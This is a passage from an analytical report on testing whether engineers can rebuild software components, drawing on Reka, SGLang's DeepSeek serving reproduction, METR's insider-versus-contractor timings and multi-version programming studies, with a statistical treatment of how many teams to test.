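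Many of the machines that arrived were faulty. Ormazabal and colleagues published estimates of how often servers failed at several anonymous providers.

| Provider | Chips in use | Failures per week, early phase | Failures per week, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | more than 20 | 3 |
| B | 300 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| C | 100 | more than 30 | 3 |

One bad server stops the whole training job. At provider C's early rate, that would happen at least every five or six hours. Clusters tended to be more reliable if earlier customers had already used them for training across many servers, presumably because those customers had found the bad servers.

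Slow storage made this worse. Tay recalled that with a poor file system, saving a checkpoint of a 20-billion-parameter model might take 30 minutes. If training paused during each save, a team that saved after every two hours of training would spend a fifth of its time saving, and each crash would still destroy about an hour's work. Saving less often would take less time, but each crash would destroy more work. Reka installed its own file system, which was much faster but needed maintenance, and built tools for monitoring and for more efficient checkpointing. Some providers also accidentally deleted its checkpoints.

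Reka bore most of the cost of these failures. Tay told Latent Space that when one faulty server stopped 500 chips for four hours, the provider would think of refunding only that server. His estimates of how much computing he could buy had assumed Google-like reliability, and they were badly wrong.

A company rebuilding its stack on its own cluster would avoid much of this trouble. But if it had to move to a new provider, its engineers would need skills that a test on well-run machines doesn't measure.

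### Meta's rebuild

Two years later, Meta reported a much larger rebuild but gave far less detail. *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) says Meta Superintelligence Labs "rebuilt our AI stack from the ground up" in nine months. According to Fortune (2026), Meta's technical post said the work included improvements to model architecture, optimisation and data curation. Those are parts of the training recipe, and it is unclear how much of its storage, scheduling or serving software Meta replaced.

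Meta also brought in experienced people from elsewhere. A Meta executive told Big Technology that the team behind Llama 4, an earlier Meta model, had lacked the exploratory research that other labs were still doing, and had fallen behind on reasoning and other important techniques. Meta then secured more computing power and hired new researchers. Their position was much easier than Reka's because they joined a rich company with its own engineers and data centres.

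The announcement is a product launch and omits what the new researchers remembered, what they missed and which attempts failed. Those are the parts of Tay's account that help in designing a test. Meta's speed is also poor evidence of what its people could do alone, because AI was writing a large share of the code at other leading labs during those nine months.

### How DeepSeek served its models

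SGLang's engineers had a more definite target than Reka's, because they were trying to match a particular system. It depended on two techniques.

The first separates reading a prompt from writing the answer. Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A model can process thousands of a prompt's tokens at once, so the speed of this phase, called prefill, depends on how fast the chips can calculate. The model then writes the answer one token at a time. For each new token, it needs the stored intermediate results for all the earlier ones, so the speed of this phase, called decode, depends mainly on how fast the chips can fetch data from memory. If the same chips do both jobs, one user's long prompt interrupts the answers that other users are waiting for.

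DeepSeek ran each phase on its own chips. In SGLang's version, a decode server sets aside memory for the conversation, and a prefill server processes the prompt and sends it the intermediate results. The decode server then generates the answer.

The other technique, expert parallelism, suits the structure of DeepSeek's models. Most layers of DeepSeek-V3 contain 256 sub-networks called experts, and the model selects eight of them for each token. Engineers spread the experts over many chips, so each chip stores only a few and has memory left for more conversations. The system needs those extra conversations because chips are efficient only when they process many tokens together, and the average expert receives just ten tokens from a batch of 320.

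Spreading the experts out creates a lot of traffic, since each token has to travel to the chips that hold its experts and the results have to come back. DeepSeek split each batch in two so that the chips could calculate on one half while the other was in transit. Some experts also receive many more tokens than others, and the whole system has to wait for the busiest chip. DeepSeek therefore added 32 places for copies of busy experts and arranged the experts across the resulting 288 places to even out the load. In SGLang's tests, this balancing made prefill about 1.5 times as fast and decode about 2.5 times as fast.

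### How close SGLang came

The SGLang team's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (LMSYS, 2025) reports tests on 12 servers with eight H100 chips each. The post compares the results with two sets of figures from DeepSeek, one from a day of real service and one from a benchmark.

| | Input tokens per second per server | Output tokens per second per server |
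|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, real service | 32,206 | 14,800 |
| DeepSeek, benchmark | 62,713 | 18,598 |
| SGLang, measured | 50,302 | 22,282 |
| SGLang, partly simulated | 59,337 | 17,373 |

DeepSeek also reported an input figure of 73,700 for its live service, but that figure includes text whose intermediate results it had already stored. The table excludes such text.

SGLang's measured input speed was 20% below DeepSeek's benchmark. But that benchmark simulated a perfectly even load on the experts, as DeepSeek (2025) noted when it published the data. When SGLang's engineers also simulated an even load, the gap shrank to about 5%.

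SGLang appears to have beaten DeepSeek on output, but its test used shorter conversations, which take less memory and less work per token. SGLang's were 2,000 tokens long, while DeepSeek's were about twice as long in the benchmark and averaged 4,989 tokens in real service. The simulated result, which was 6.6% below DeepSeek's benchmark, is a fairer comparison. DeepSeek's model can guess more than one token ahead. SGLang had not yet fully integrated this feature, so the engineers imitated the extra computation with dummy operations and assumed that 70% of the guesses would be right.

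The hardware favoured SGLang slightly, because DeepSeek used H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. But DeepSeek's decode system spread its experts over 144 chips and SGLang's over 72, so each of SGLang's chips had to hold twice as many experts.

SGLang tested prefill and decode separately, each time assuming that the other phase would never be a bottleneck. DeepSeek's benchmark did the same. A real service has to handle both phases at once, with traffic that rises by day and falls at night. SGLang also balanced its experts using data that matched the test, which an operator can't do for future traffic.

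SGLang's engineers came close to DeepSeek's benchmark, but they did not show that they could take over its service. Users would have noticed immediately that SGLang produced about ten tokens a second, while DeepSeek reported an average of 20 to 22 in real service. SGLang also took between two and five seconds to produce the first token. Its engineers had concentrated on total output and listed these delays as work still to do.

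The speeds are now out of date. By September 2025, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek on GB200 NVL72 with PD and Large Scale EP* (2025) had reported 4.8 times as much output per chip on newer hardware, partly from less precise arithmetic.

### What DeepSeek had already published

SGLang's engineers could draw on an unusual amount of public material. DeepSeek's *open-infra-index* (2025) lists most of it.

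| Date | Release | What it provided |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Papers on the DeepSeek-V2 model and the Fire-Flyer computing cluster | Earlier versions of the architecture, and the design of DeepSeek's hardware |
| December 2024 | DeepSeek-V3 weights and technical report | The model itself, and how DeepSeek trained and served it |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 weights and paper | A reasoning model with the same architecture |
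| Late February 2025 | FlashMLA | Code for the attention calculations in decode |
| | DeepEP | Code for sending tokens to experts and back |
| | DeepGEMM | Code for fast matrix multiplication |
| | DualPipe | A schedule for overlapping calculation and communication in training |
| | EPLB | The program that copies and places busy experts |
| | Profiling data | Detailed timings for training, prefill and decode |
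| | 3FS and Smallpond | A file system and a data-processing tool |
| About 1 March 2025 | Overview of the serving system | The layout of the live service and a day's statistics |
| April 2025 | *The Path to Open-Sourcing the DeepSeek Inference Engine* | A note about sharing the serving engine |

The V3 report had already outlined both techniques. *LLMs之MoE之DeepSeek-V3*, a Chinese guide to the report, mentions the separation of prefill from decode and the duplicate experts. The February releases supplied working code for the hardest parts, and SGLang used DeepEP, DeepGEMM and EPLB directly.

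DeepSeek had not released a complete serving engine, so SGLang's engineers had to understand the parts it had released well enough to fit them into their own. DeepEP, for example, has one mode for long prompts and another for fast generation, and a single group of chips could not use both in the way SGLang needed. The engineers solved this by separating prompt processing, called prefill, from generation. They also found that during prefill, DeepEP made the CPU wait for messages from other chips, which could leave the GPUs idle. They fixed this by having the CPU give the GPUs their calculations before it started waiting.

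The timing data let SGLang's engineers compare each step with DeepSeek's and see where they were losing time. One step, which collects the experts' results, took twice as long as DeepSeek's. They suspected that their chips were finishing an earlier step too soon and then waiting, so they artificially slowed the earlier step, and the difference disappeared. A team with only an overall speed target would have found this much harder to diagnose.

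For the checkpoint loader, comparable help would be a paper explaining the file format, working code for reading each kind of file, and a timed log of a successful restart. The team would only have to write the program that joins the pieces of code together. In a rebuild test, this help would count as access to source code, although the code SGLang used was public. SGLang's success is good evidence that outsiders can work from generous documentation, but very little evidence about whether they could have invented DeepEP.

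A better test of regenerable understanding would have given a team only the V3 report, the weights and a target speed. It is probably too late to run that test fairly, because many of the engineers who could attempt it have since worked with DeepSeek's code. A company that plans to publish a component should therefore test outsiders first. It can give them an overall target speed but should withhold the step-by-step timings, which reveal much of the design.

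SGLang was still using DeepEP and EPLB more than a year later. LMSYS's *Improving DeepEP MoE Load Balance in SGLang with Waterfill and LPLB* (2026) describes two new ways to reduce the remaining load imbalance. The engineers understood the system well enough to improve it. They had no reason to try replacing the libraries, so it is unknown whether they could have.

The amount of work the reproduction took is also hard to estimate. The post appeared about nine weeks after DeepSeek's overview, but SGLang had started adapting its software to DeepSeek's models earlier. Engineers from Nvidia, LinkedIn and several other projects helped, and a cloud company provided the 96 chips. One of the code changes the team listed was to DeepEP itself. A small team in a rebuild test would not have this head start, outside help or hardware.

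### Attempts nobody hears about

Reka's founders believed they could train a strong model, and investors agreed. SGLang's team already maintained a leading serving program. People who expect to fail seldom start such projects, so these results can't show how a typical group of engineers would do.

Failed attempts are also much less likely to become blog posts. The Latent Space interviewer told Tay that a lot of people who train models end up in the middle of the pack. If 20 teams attempted a rebuild and each had a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 88%. The public would then probably read an impressive account of a rebuild that nine in ten teams would fail to complete.

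Like SGLang, the open-source serving program vLLM has served DeepSeek's models with their experts spread over many chips. This makes it less likely that SGLang's reproduction succeeded by luck, but vLLM's team is hardly typical either.

Researchers could better estimate the failure rate by starting from a list of attempts. For Reka, they could find every startup that raised money in 2023 to train large models, then check how many produced a competitive one within a year. For open-source serving software, they could search public repositories for unfinished attempts to add the same features. Inside a company, organisers can register each rebuild test before it begins.

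Voluntary teams also choose their own goals and when to stop. The SGLang team reported success when total output was close to DeepSeek's, although individual answers still arrived at half the speed. Working on total output first was sensible, but a rebuild test with limits on both total output and response speed might have failed the same software.

Neither project excluded AI help. Programmers were already using coding assistants in 2023, and the assistants were much better by spring 2025. Neither team reported how much of its code the assistants wrote.

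A simple ban on AI would also rule out part of how Reka developed its models. Ormazabal and colleagues had their models write some of the training examples for long documents, and they used Reka Core to grade answers from other versions during development. Many training stacks now contain models that do such jobs, and a team forbidden to run them could not rebuild those stacks. The organisers could allow specific models to generate or grade data as part of the stack, log everything the team sends them, and forbid anyone to ask them about the code.

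## The same tasks given to insiders and outsiders: METR's comparison

METR has made a small comparison of insiders and outsiders on the same tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reports that contractors hired to fix problems in METR's own code took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintain that code. The Reka and SGLang results can't show how much slower outsiders are, because no insiders did the same work alongside those engineers.

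### Six tasks, four comparisons

The researchers took five recent issues (written requests to fix or change something) from an internal repository. One issue contained two unrelated jobs, so they split it, which gave them six tasks. The maintainers had done all six as part of their normal work, but the paper gives contractors' times for only four. Maintainers graded the solutions as they would review a colleague's code. A solution got 1 if they could merge it as it was, 0.75 if it had only small blemishes, 0.25 if it needed minor changes before merging, and 0 if it was fundamentally wrong.

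| Task | Maintainer (minutes) | Contractor (minutes) | Ratio | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a script that fails to save a chart | 5 | 81 | 16.2 | 1 |
| Correct the weighting in a statistical calculation | 20 | 113 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| Add simple comments to ten files | 5 | 93 | 18.6 | 0.75 |
| One half of the split issue (contractor did a slight variant) | 5 | 69 | 13.8 | 1 |
| The other half of the split issue | 235 | none | | |
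| A further issue | 20 | none | | |

The lowest ratio is an underestimate, because the contractor stopped after 113 minutes with a solution the maintainers could not yet merge. The only long task has no contractor time. The four comparisons cover 35 of the 290 minutes the maintainers spent on the six tasks.

The differences in minutes vary much less than the ratios. The contractors needed 64 to 93 minutes more than the maintainers, whether the job took a maintainer 5 minutes or 20. This looks more like a fixed amount of time spent getting started than like working at a tenth of the speed. Other METR recordings are consistent with this. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 attempts at self-contained tasks and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer.

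If the extra time were fixed at about 80 minutes, it would add only 3% to a 40-hour job. A checkpoint loader takes longer to learn than a script that saves charts, so the extra time would surely grow with the component, but nobody knows how fast. A company therefore shouldn't multiply its authors' rebuild time by 5 or 18 to predict how long outsiders would need.

### What the ratio mixes together

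The contractors may have been less skilled than the maintainers. They didn't know the code, and they may have had fewer documents to consult. Kwa and colleagues do not report which documents either group used or how many contractors took part, so we can't tell how much each of these causes contributed to the ratio.

The contractors' questions give some hints about what knowledge they lacked. One was "what is DVC?", a tool for managing data and the steps of an analysis. Another was "what is bootstrapping again?", a statistical method for estimating uncertainty by resampling the data. Not knowing DVC is unfamiliarity with a tool METR happens to use, while forgetting bootstrapping is a gap in general knowledge. Public web pages explain both, so neither question is evidence that the contractors needed METR's internal documents.

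In the task of adding comments, the contractor presumably spent most of the 93 minutes finding out what the ten files did and how METR wanted the comments to look. Lack of general skill was probably not the main problem, since any professional programmer can write a comment.

Kwa and colleagues attribute much of the difference to "context", which they define as information that experienced employees use but that is neither in the task description nor known to most outside experts. A maintainer may guess a bug's cause from earlier bugs, find it quickly because they know the codebase, and know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair. A company could write down its earlier bugs and priorities, but finding one's way quickly around the code comes mostly from practice, so documents can supply only part of this context.

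METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which explains its current methods, compares the people METR times to "a new hire or freelance contractor". This comparison is good enough for METR's purpose, which is to measure how hard tasks are for AI models. A rebuild test has to distinguish between the two, because a new hire has the company's documents and some experience with its tools, while a freelancer may have neither.

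The company also needs to know the cause to choose a remedy. If outsiders are slow because they lack documents, it can improve its documents and give them to whoever it brings in. If they are slow because they don't know the tools, it might replace its own tools with common open-source ones. If the original authors are simply better engineers, neither change will help much.

### Varying people and access separately

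To separate the effect of the people from the effect of their access, the organisers give several teams the same task and change either the people or the access level, but not both. METR changed only the access in its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster, and METR randomly assigned each person one of two AI models. People with the stronger model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with the weaker one, Opus 4.6, reached in eight. A rebuild test would forbid both models, but its organisers could randomly assign access to internal documents in the same way.

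Suppose a company runs such a test for a checkpoint loader, and the teams need the following numbers of working days to build a passing replacement. The figures are invented.

| Team | Memory only | Public sources | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original authors | 6 | not tested | 4 |
| Newcomers | not tested | not tested | 12 |
| Outside team | not tested | 40 | 16 |

A company that tested only the authors working from memory and the outsiders using public sources would find that the outsiders took nearly seven times as long. That ratio would be similar to METR's and hard to interpret for the same reason.

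The other results help to explain the gap. With internal documents, the outsiders need 16 days instead of 40, making them 2.5 times as fast, while the authors need four days instead of six, making them 1.5 times as fast. The documents help the authors less because they already know much of what the documents contain. The internal documents alone may have sped the authors up by less than 1.5 times, because their gain also includes any benefit from public sources, which they lacked when they worked from memory.

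With internal documents, outsiders need 16 days and newcomers 12. If the teams are equally skilled, this difference reflects the newcomers' familiarity with in-house tools, such as those for getting chips, running trials and reading logs. The newcomers still take three times as long as the original authors, who have the same documents and know the same tools. That factor of three is the advantage of having built this component, or of having directed the agents that built it. It reflects knowledge that the existing documents don't convey, which is the kind Naur was concerned with.

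Outsiders with public sources need 40 days, while authors with internal documents need four. This tenfold difference is the product of three factors: 2.5 for the documents, 1.33 for the tools and 3 for knowledge of the component. But the documents may not speed up everyone by a factor of 2.5. That figure holds for outsiders, and for authors it is at most 1.5. The gain for newcomers is unknown because none of them worked without documents. If they gained as much as the outsiders did, they would need 30 days without documents, but they might need only 20 if they had already absorbed much of the material at work.

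Every team, including the outsiders, has to be able to do the task, so all of them should write both the saving and the loading code, in any format they choose. This makes the documents look less useful than they would be in a real repair, where the new loader must read existing checkpoints. A description of the old format won't help a team write a new one, but accounts of past crashes and of the storage system's quirks still will. The company could run a second comparison, without the outsiders who have no documents, in which the teams replace only the loader.

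Nobody should rebuild the same component twice, because the second attempt would benefit from the first. The organisers can use different people for each access level, or give the same people several components of similar difficulty. METR used something like the second approach in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). Experienced maintainers worked on real issues in repositories they knew well, and METR randomly decided for each issue whether they could use AI. Since the same people worked under both conditions, differences in skill could not explain the result.

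Documents are harder to take away than AI tools because people remember what they have read. Authors must therefore rebuild one component from memory before rebuilding another with documents, and outsiders must start with only public sources. This order makes the documents look more helpful than they are, because everyone has had some practice by the second component. A company with enough people can avoid this by giving the documents to one team and not to another.

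### Matching the teams

A company can randomly choose which outside team gets the documents, but it can't randomly choose who designed the loader two years ago. It may have given that job to its best engineers. If so, the authors' threefold advantage over the newcomers would partly reflect talent, and better documents would not close the gap.

Credentials are a poor way to match people. METR says the contractors it hires for its timed tasks have about five years of relevant experience on average, and that most attended one of the world's top 100 universities. A better way is to give every candidate the same short task before the test, without AI help. The task should require the same general skills as the rebuild but use none of the company's tools. For the loader, candidates might repair an open-source program that copies files between machines. The organisers could then form teams with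 similar scores. If all the authors score higher than everyone else, the teams can't be matched, and the company should report this along with the times.

Recruits who have accepted a job but not yet started would make a good outside team. They have passed the same interviews as newcomers hired a few months earlier, but they have not seen any internal material. A company that compared the two groups would be comparing people of roughly equal ability, with only the newcomers knowing the tools. The recruits might work unusually hard to impress their new employer, although the newcomers have a similar incentive.

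For components that don't exist yet, the company could choose the authors at random. It would pick two equally able groups of engineers, randomly assign one to build the next component, and test both a year later, with the builders as authors and the others as newcomers. This is the cleanest way to measure what engineers learn from building something, particularly when they build it by directing AI agents. But it takes a year, and managers may dislike giving important work to a randomly chosen group.

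Organisers should also keep people from choosing their own tasks. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data, ErnestScribbler (2026) points out that stronger people may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make those tasks look easier than they are. Similarly, if the most confident outsiders in a rebuild test volunteered to work without documents, the documents would seem less useful than they are.

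The organisers need to define "newcomer" in months. Kwa and colleagues suggest that new hires begin to complete onboarding after about a month, though they cite a range of a few weeks to more than a year. Someone in their first week may barely know how to start a job on the cluster, and would perform much like an outsider who has been given the documents. The organisers might choose people who have worked there for three to six months and publish that range of tenure.

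The outsiders could also have a day to try out the machines before the clock starts. If the company would bring in outside engineers during an emergency, that first confused day is part of the delay it needs to measure. But the confusion also makes it harder to tell how good the company's documents are. Recording the first day separately lets the company report the results with or without it.

Pay can distort the results as much as skill can. METR's contractors earned bonuses for succeeding and for working faster than others. Kwa and colleagues concede that this encouraged some of them to guess quickly or to give up early and move on to a task that looked more profitable. The contractors could spend up to eight hours on a task, but by the method Kwa and colleagues used for AI models, the task length at which people succeeded half the time was only about 1.5 hours, a figure they consider artificially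 low. An outside team paid by the day has the opposite incentive, because it earns more by taking longer.

The original authors usually draw a salary regardless of the result, and they may see the test as an interruption. Their managers should free them from other work for the whole period. It is reasonable to pay every participant for the full period, even if they finish early, and to give every team that passes the same bonus. A large bonus for speed would tempt people to skip checks, and a hastily written loader may fail only after the test is over.

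The maintainers in METR's comparison also graded everyone's work. Their grades correlated with one another at 88–91%, compared with 50–60% when contractors tried grading. Insiders therefore seem to be the better graders, provided they don't know whose work they are grading. Contractors also took longer to grade, but only a little over twice as long, averaging 8 minutes per solution against the maintainers' 3.5. The gap between insiders and outsiders evidently depends a lot on the task, and a test that only asked people to review code would have made the outsiders look much better.

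### Attempts that never finish

Some teams will never produce a working replacement. If the organisers average only the times of the teams that succeed, the result leaves out the worst failures.

METR estimates task length from the times of successful attempts, combined as a geometric mean, which gives less weight to a few very slow people than an ordinary average does. ErnestScribbler notes that some of these estimates rest on only a few attempts, so dropping one or two can change the result considerably. On longer tasks, often fewer than half of the attempts succeeded, and Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their figures for those tasks are probably too short. When ErnestScribbler accounted for failed attempts, the estimated length of tasks that AI models can handle rose by 28–47%.

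In a rebuild test, the bias can even reverse the result. Suppose, again with invented figures, that ten equally good outside teams have a limit of 60 days. Five work with public sources, and the other five also have internal documents.

| | Days taken by each team | Average of completed attempts | Median of all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public sources | 20, 25, 30, unfinished, unfinished | 25 | 30 |
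| Internal documents | 14, 18, 20, 42, 46 | 28 | 20 |

The documents helped every kind of team. The fast ones became faster, and the two weakest finished instead of failing. The average time of completed attempts still rose from 25 days to 28, because it now included the two weakest teams. The median, the time of the middle team, fell from 30 days to 20. It can include unfinished attempts because the organisers only need to know that those teams took longer than the middle one.

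The median works only if more than half of the teams finish. Otherwise, the organisers can report how many teams had finished by each date, which shows whether the rest were likely to succeed with a little more time. They should not count an unfinished attempt as 60 days when calculating an average, because the team might have needed 61 days or 600.

The organisers should ask everyone who quits why they left, and decide in advance how to count each reason. An engineer who leaves after two weeks without progress has probably failed, but quitting because of illness is not evidence about the loader. The organisers should also keep paying people who are stuck, since METR's experience suggests that some will otherwise leave for easier work.

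Another solution is to fix the time and compare progress. In RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering tasks from 2024, outside experts had eight hours to get the best score they could. METR then used the average score of those who spent seven to nine hours as the standard for AI models. Some of these selected experts necessarily fell below the standard, because it was their own average. They were also allowed to use AI tools, so their scores don't measure what they could have done unaided.

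A loader can have a graded score too. The organisers might give one point each for restoring the weights, the optimiser's state and the position in the training data, and a fourth for resuming on fewer chips. If they save a copy of the work every evening, they can find the day the team with documents matched the other team's final score. METR made the same comparison when it found that 4.4 hours with one model were equivalent to eight with the other. The score can mislead, since a loader that restores everything except the optimiser's state gets three points out of four and could still ruin a training run.

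The organisers should also choose their average before seeing the results, because a company free to choose afterwards will probably choose the one it likes. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) reanalysed METR's study of maintainers working with and without AI in early 2025. It found that AI made the developers 19% slower by one reasonable summary of the data and added 24% to their hours by another. METR's comparison of maintainers and contractors has the same ambiguity. The contractors took 10 times as long in total on the four tasks, but the geometric mean of the four ratios is about 12. The total is more useful to a manager planning the work, and the geometric mean better describes a typical task.

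### What to keep when money is short

Timing people takes a lot of effort, even for METR. Kwa and colleagues used more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and still had to estimate the length of 21 tasks. METR now needs longer tasks as well. In May 2026, it warned that its estimates of how long a task AI models can handle were unreliable above 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models' abilities are also getting harder to measure. A rebuild of a real component would take a team much longer than 16 hours.

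In the invented loader example, the five tests take a total of 78 days of team time, with one team per test. A real company would want more teams per test, because a single team may be unusually fast or slow. A company on a small budget could run only the three natural pairings: original authors from memory, newcomers with documents, and outsiders with public sources. These take 58 days but would leave the gaps between results unexplained, because any two of them differ in both people and access.

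A better choice is to test the authors from memory, the authors with documents and the newcomers with documents. This takes only 22 days and gives two clean comparisons that the company can act on. Comparing the authors' two results shows how much they have forgotten that the documents can restore. Comparing the authors' and newcomers' results with documents shows how much the authors know that the documents don't convey.

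If there is only one group of authors, they can rebuild one component from memory and then a similar one with documents. The practice they get from the first will make the documents look somewhat more useful than they are. If there is no similar component, the authors can start from memory and receive the documents on a date fixed in advance. If they have been stuck for three days and solve the problem an hour after opening the manual, the log will show what they had forgotten, but not how fast they would have been with the manual from the start.

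The next test to add gives outside engineers the company's internal documents and takes another 16 days. It shows whether the company could bring in outsiders during an emergency and whether its unusual tools would slow them down.

Outsiders with public sources should usually be tested last, because their 40 days account for more than half the cost of the full design. The company needs this test if it wants to know whether it could recover after losing both its staff and its documents, or how easily a competitor could copy the component. It can halve the cost of this test by stopping the team after 20 days. If the outsiders with documents finished in 16 days and those without are still working on day 20, the documents made the work at least 1.25 times as fast. This would show that the documents matter, although the company would not learn that the true figure was 2.5.

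## How many teams to test

In the invented loader example, a single team took each test. Using one team costs less, but capable teams often get very different results from the same task, so the company could not tell whether a gap came from the documents or from the teams. In two experiments, researchers gave one specification to several teams and measured how much the results differed and how many mistakes the teams shared.

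### Four companies, one system

*Variability and Reproducibility in Software Engineering* (Anda, Sjøberg and Mockus, 2009) describes how Simula, a Norwegian research laboratory, bought the same web application four times. Simula sent an 11-page specification to 81 software companies, and 35 bid. The standard deviation of the bid prices was about two thirds of the average, more than three times the relative spread in bids for Norwegian road projects of similar size.

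Simula hired four of the companies. Each supplied two developers and a project manager, all with roughly three years' experience, and all four companies used the same programming language. Company D, the most expensive, charged 6.4 times as much as Company C, the cheapest.

| Company, cheapest first | Customer's effort (hours) | Time to delivery (days) | Reliability | Usability score | Maintainability |
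|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 155 | 79 | Poor | 84 | Poor |
| A | 85–108 | More than 81 | Good | 113 | Good |
| B | 85–108 | More than 81 | Good | 86 | Poor |
| D | 85–108 | 65 | Fair | 117 | Good |

All four delivered a working system, and all were late. A higher price didn't reliably mean a better system, since B charged more than A and did worse on usability and maintainability. Some of the causes had little to do with skill. One of A's developers left on a long vacation halfway through. B's developers worked part time in separate offices and stuck rigidly to a textbook design method, apparently because they thought Simula expected it.

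How many teams a company needs depends on what it measures. Among the four teams Anda and colleagues studied, the standard deviation of defects, weighted by severity, was about half the average. With that much variation, a company would need about 23 teams to estimate the average to within 20% with 95% confidence. Delivery times varied much less, with a standard deviation of at most a seventh of the average, so two or three teams would be enough. These figures are rough because they come from only four teams, and Anda and colleagues deliberately picked companies with very different prices.

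### Twenty-seven programs, many shared failures

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested an assumption behind N-version programming, a method for making software more reliable. Several people or teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's answer. The method works best if the programs fail independently, meaning that one program's failure on an input doesn't make another's failure on it more likely.

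Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether a simple anti-missile system should launch an interceptor. They could use any reference books but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers used a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same mistakes from all of them. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program.

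Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, including two cases on which eight failed. If the programs had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been only about 126 such cases. The excess was about 100 standard deviations, so Knight and Leveson rejected independence for this problem.

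Keeping the programmers apart did not prevent shared mistakes. In the preliminary analysis, every shared fault involved programs from both universities. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the task required. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder and lead different people to make the same errors.

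Algirdas Avizienis, a leading proponent of N-version programming, and several of his former students blamed what he called the "casual programming process" in the experiment. They argued that a more disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that they could find no evidence that the critics' own experiments had tested for independence. A NASA study of 20 programs had also rejected independence, even though it used a development method close to the one the critics favoured and one of them had worked on it.

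Voting reduced failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Their programs failed on average about 700 times per million cases, while groups of three with a majority vote failed about 40 times. If the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed about once per million. *Modeling software design diversity*, a review of the research, also finds clear evidence that separate versions improve reliability, but no agreement on how much. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence for life-critical software, where failures must be extremely rare.

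In a rebuild test, agreement between three teams' loaders is therefore weak evidence that the loaders are right, and the organisers should compare each one with the original. If every team fails the same check, the organisers should also reread the task, because its wording may be at fault. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave Knight and Leveson's specification to AI agents and found it ambiguous about how to compare angles, although Knight and Leveson had thought it was not to blame for the common faults they found.

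### The chance of finding a failure

Sometimes a company only wants to know whether it has a serious problem. Suppose a share p of its components would fail an audit of whether their authors understand them. If the company runs n independent audits on randomly chosen components, all the components pass with probability (1 − p)^n, so at least one fails with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. Bodkin and colleagues use this formula to work out how many audits a company needs.

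| Share that would fail | Audits for a 50% chance of at least one failure | For 90% | For 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 7 | 22 | 44 |
| 25% | 3 | 9 | 17 |

They consider 17 audits a modest budget for a quarter. Their proposed trial of 22 audits would have a 90% chance of finding at least one failure if a tenth of the work were poorly understood, but only a 68% chance if a twentieth were.

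A small company needs fewer audits, because it will not audit the same component twice. If it has 40 components and their authors don't understand ten of them, 13 random audits are enough for a 99% chance of finding at least one of those ten. A very large collection with the same proportion would need 17.

When failures are rare, auditors can find them sooner by choosing suspicious-looking work, as Bodkin and colleagues recommend. The company should report those audits separately from random ones, because only random audits give a fair estimate of the share of all work that would fail.

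The same formula applies to newcomers. If a quarter of newcomer teams could not rebuild a loader from the documents, a test of three teams would have a 58% chance of including at least one that fails. Three successes would therefore be weak evidence that the documents work for nearly everyone.

### What a run of successes shows

If n independent teams each succeed with probability s, they all succeed with probability s^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives s = 0.05^(1/n), the 95% lower bound on the success rate. If the true rate were lower, all n teams would succeed less than one time in 20.

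| Number of teams | Lower bound if all succeed | Lower bound if one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 37% | 14% |
| 5 | 55% | 34% |
| 10 | 74% | 61% |
| 20 | 86% | 78% |

Even if three out of three teams succeed, it is still possible that most teams would fail. To show that at least 90% of teams would succeed, a company needs 29 successes in a row. A single success, which Livermore claimed for its one team of physicists, gives a lower bound of only 5% on the share of teams that would succeed.

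The formula assumes that the organisers drew the teams at random from the group they want to describe. Simula's four successes would give a lower bound of 47%, but Simula had picked companies that seemed likely to finish, so the result is weak evidence about the other 77.

A small number of failures is just as hard to interpret. If three outside teams all fail, the success rate could still be as high as 63%, so three failures are not enough evidence for a company to announce that competitors cannot copy its software.

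### Teams that think alike

Two teams from the same firm may have had the same training, use the same tools and ask the same senior engineer for advice. If so, the second team's result adds less information than the result of a team from another firm would. Survey statisticians measure this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of teams from each firm and ρ is the correlation between the results of teams from the same firm. ρ is 0 if those results are no more alike than results from different firms, and 1 if teams from the same firm always succeed or fail together.

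Suppose a company tests six teams, three from each of two firms, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 2, so the six teams give about as much information as three independent ones. If all six succeed, the lower bound is roughly 37%, compared with 61% for six independent teams.

Adding teams from the same two firms soon helps very little. With ten from each, the effective number is 3.6, and it can never exceed four. Six firms with one team each would be much better and would need less than a third as many people. Nobody has measured ρ for rebuild tests, so 0.5 is only an illustration. The organisers won't know the true value either, so taking one team from each firm seems safest.

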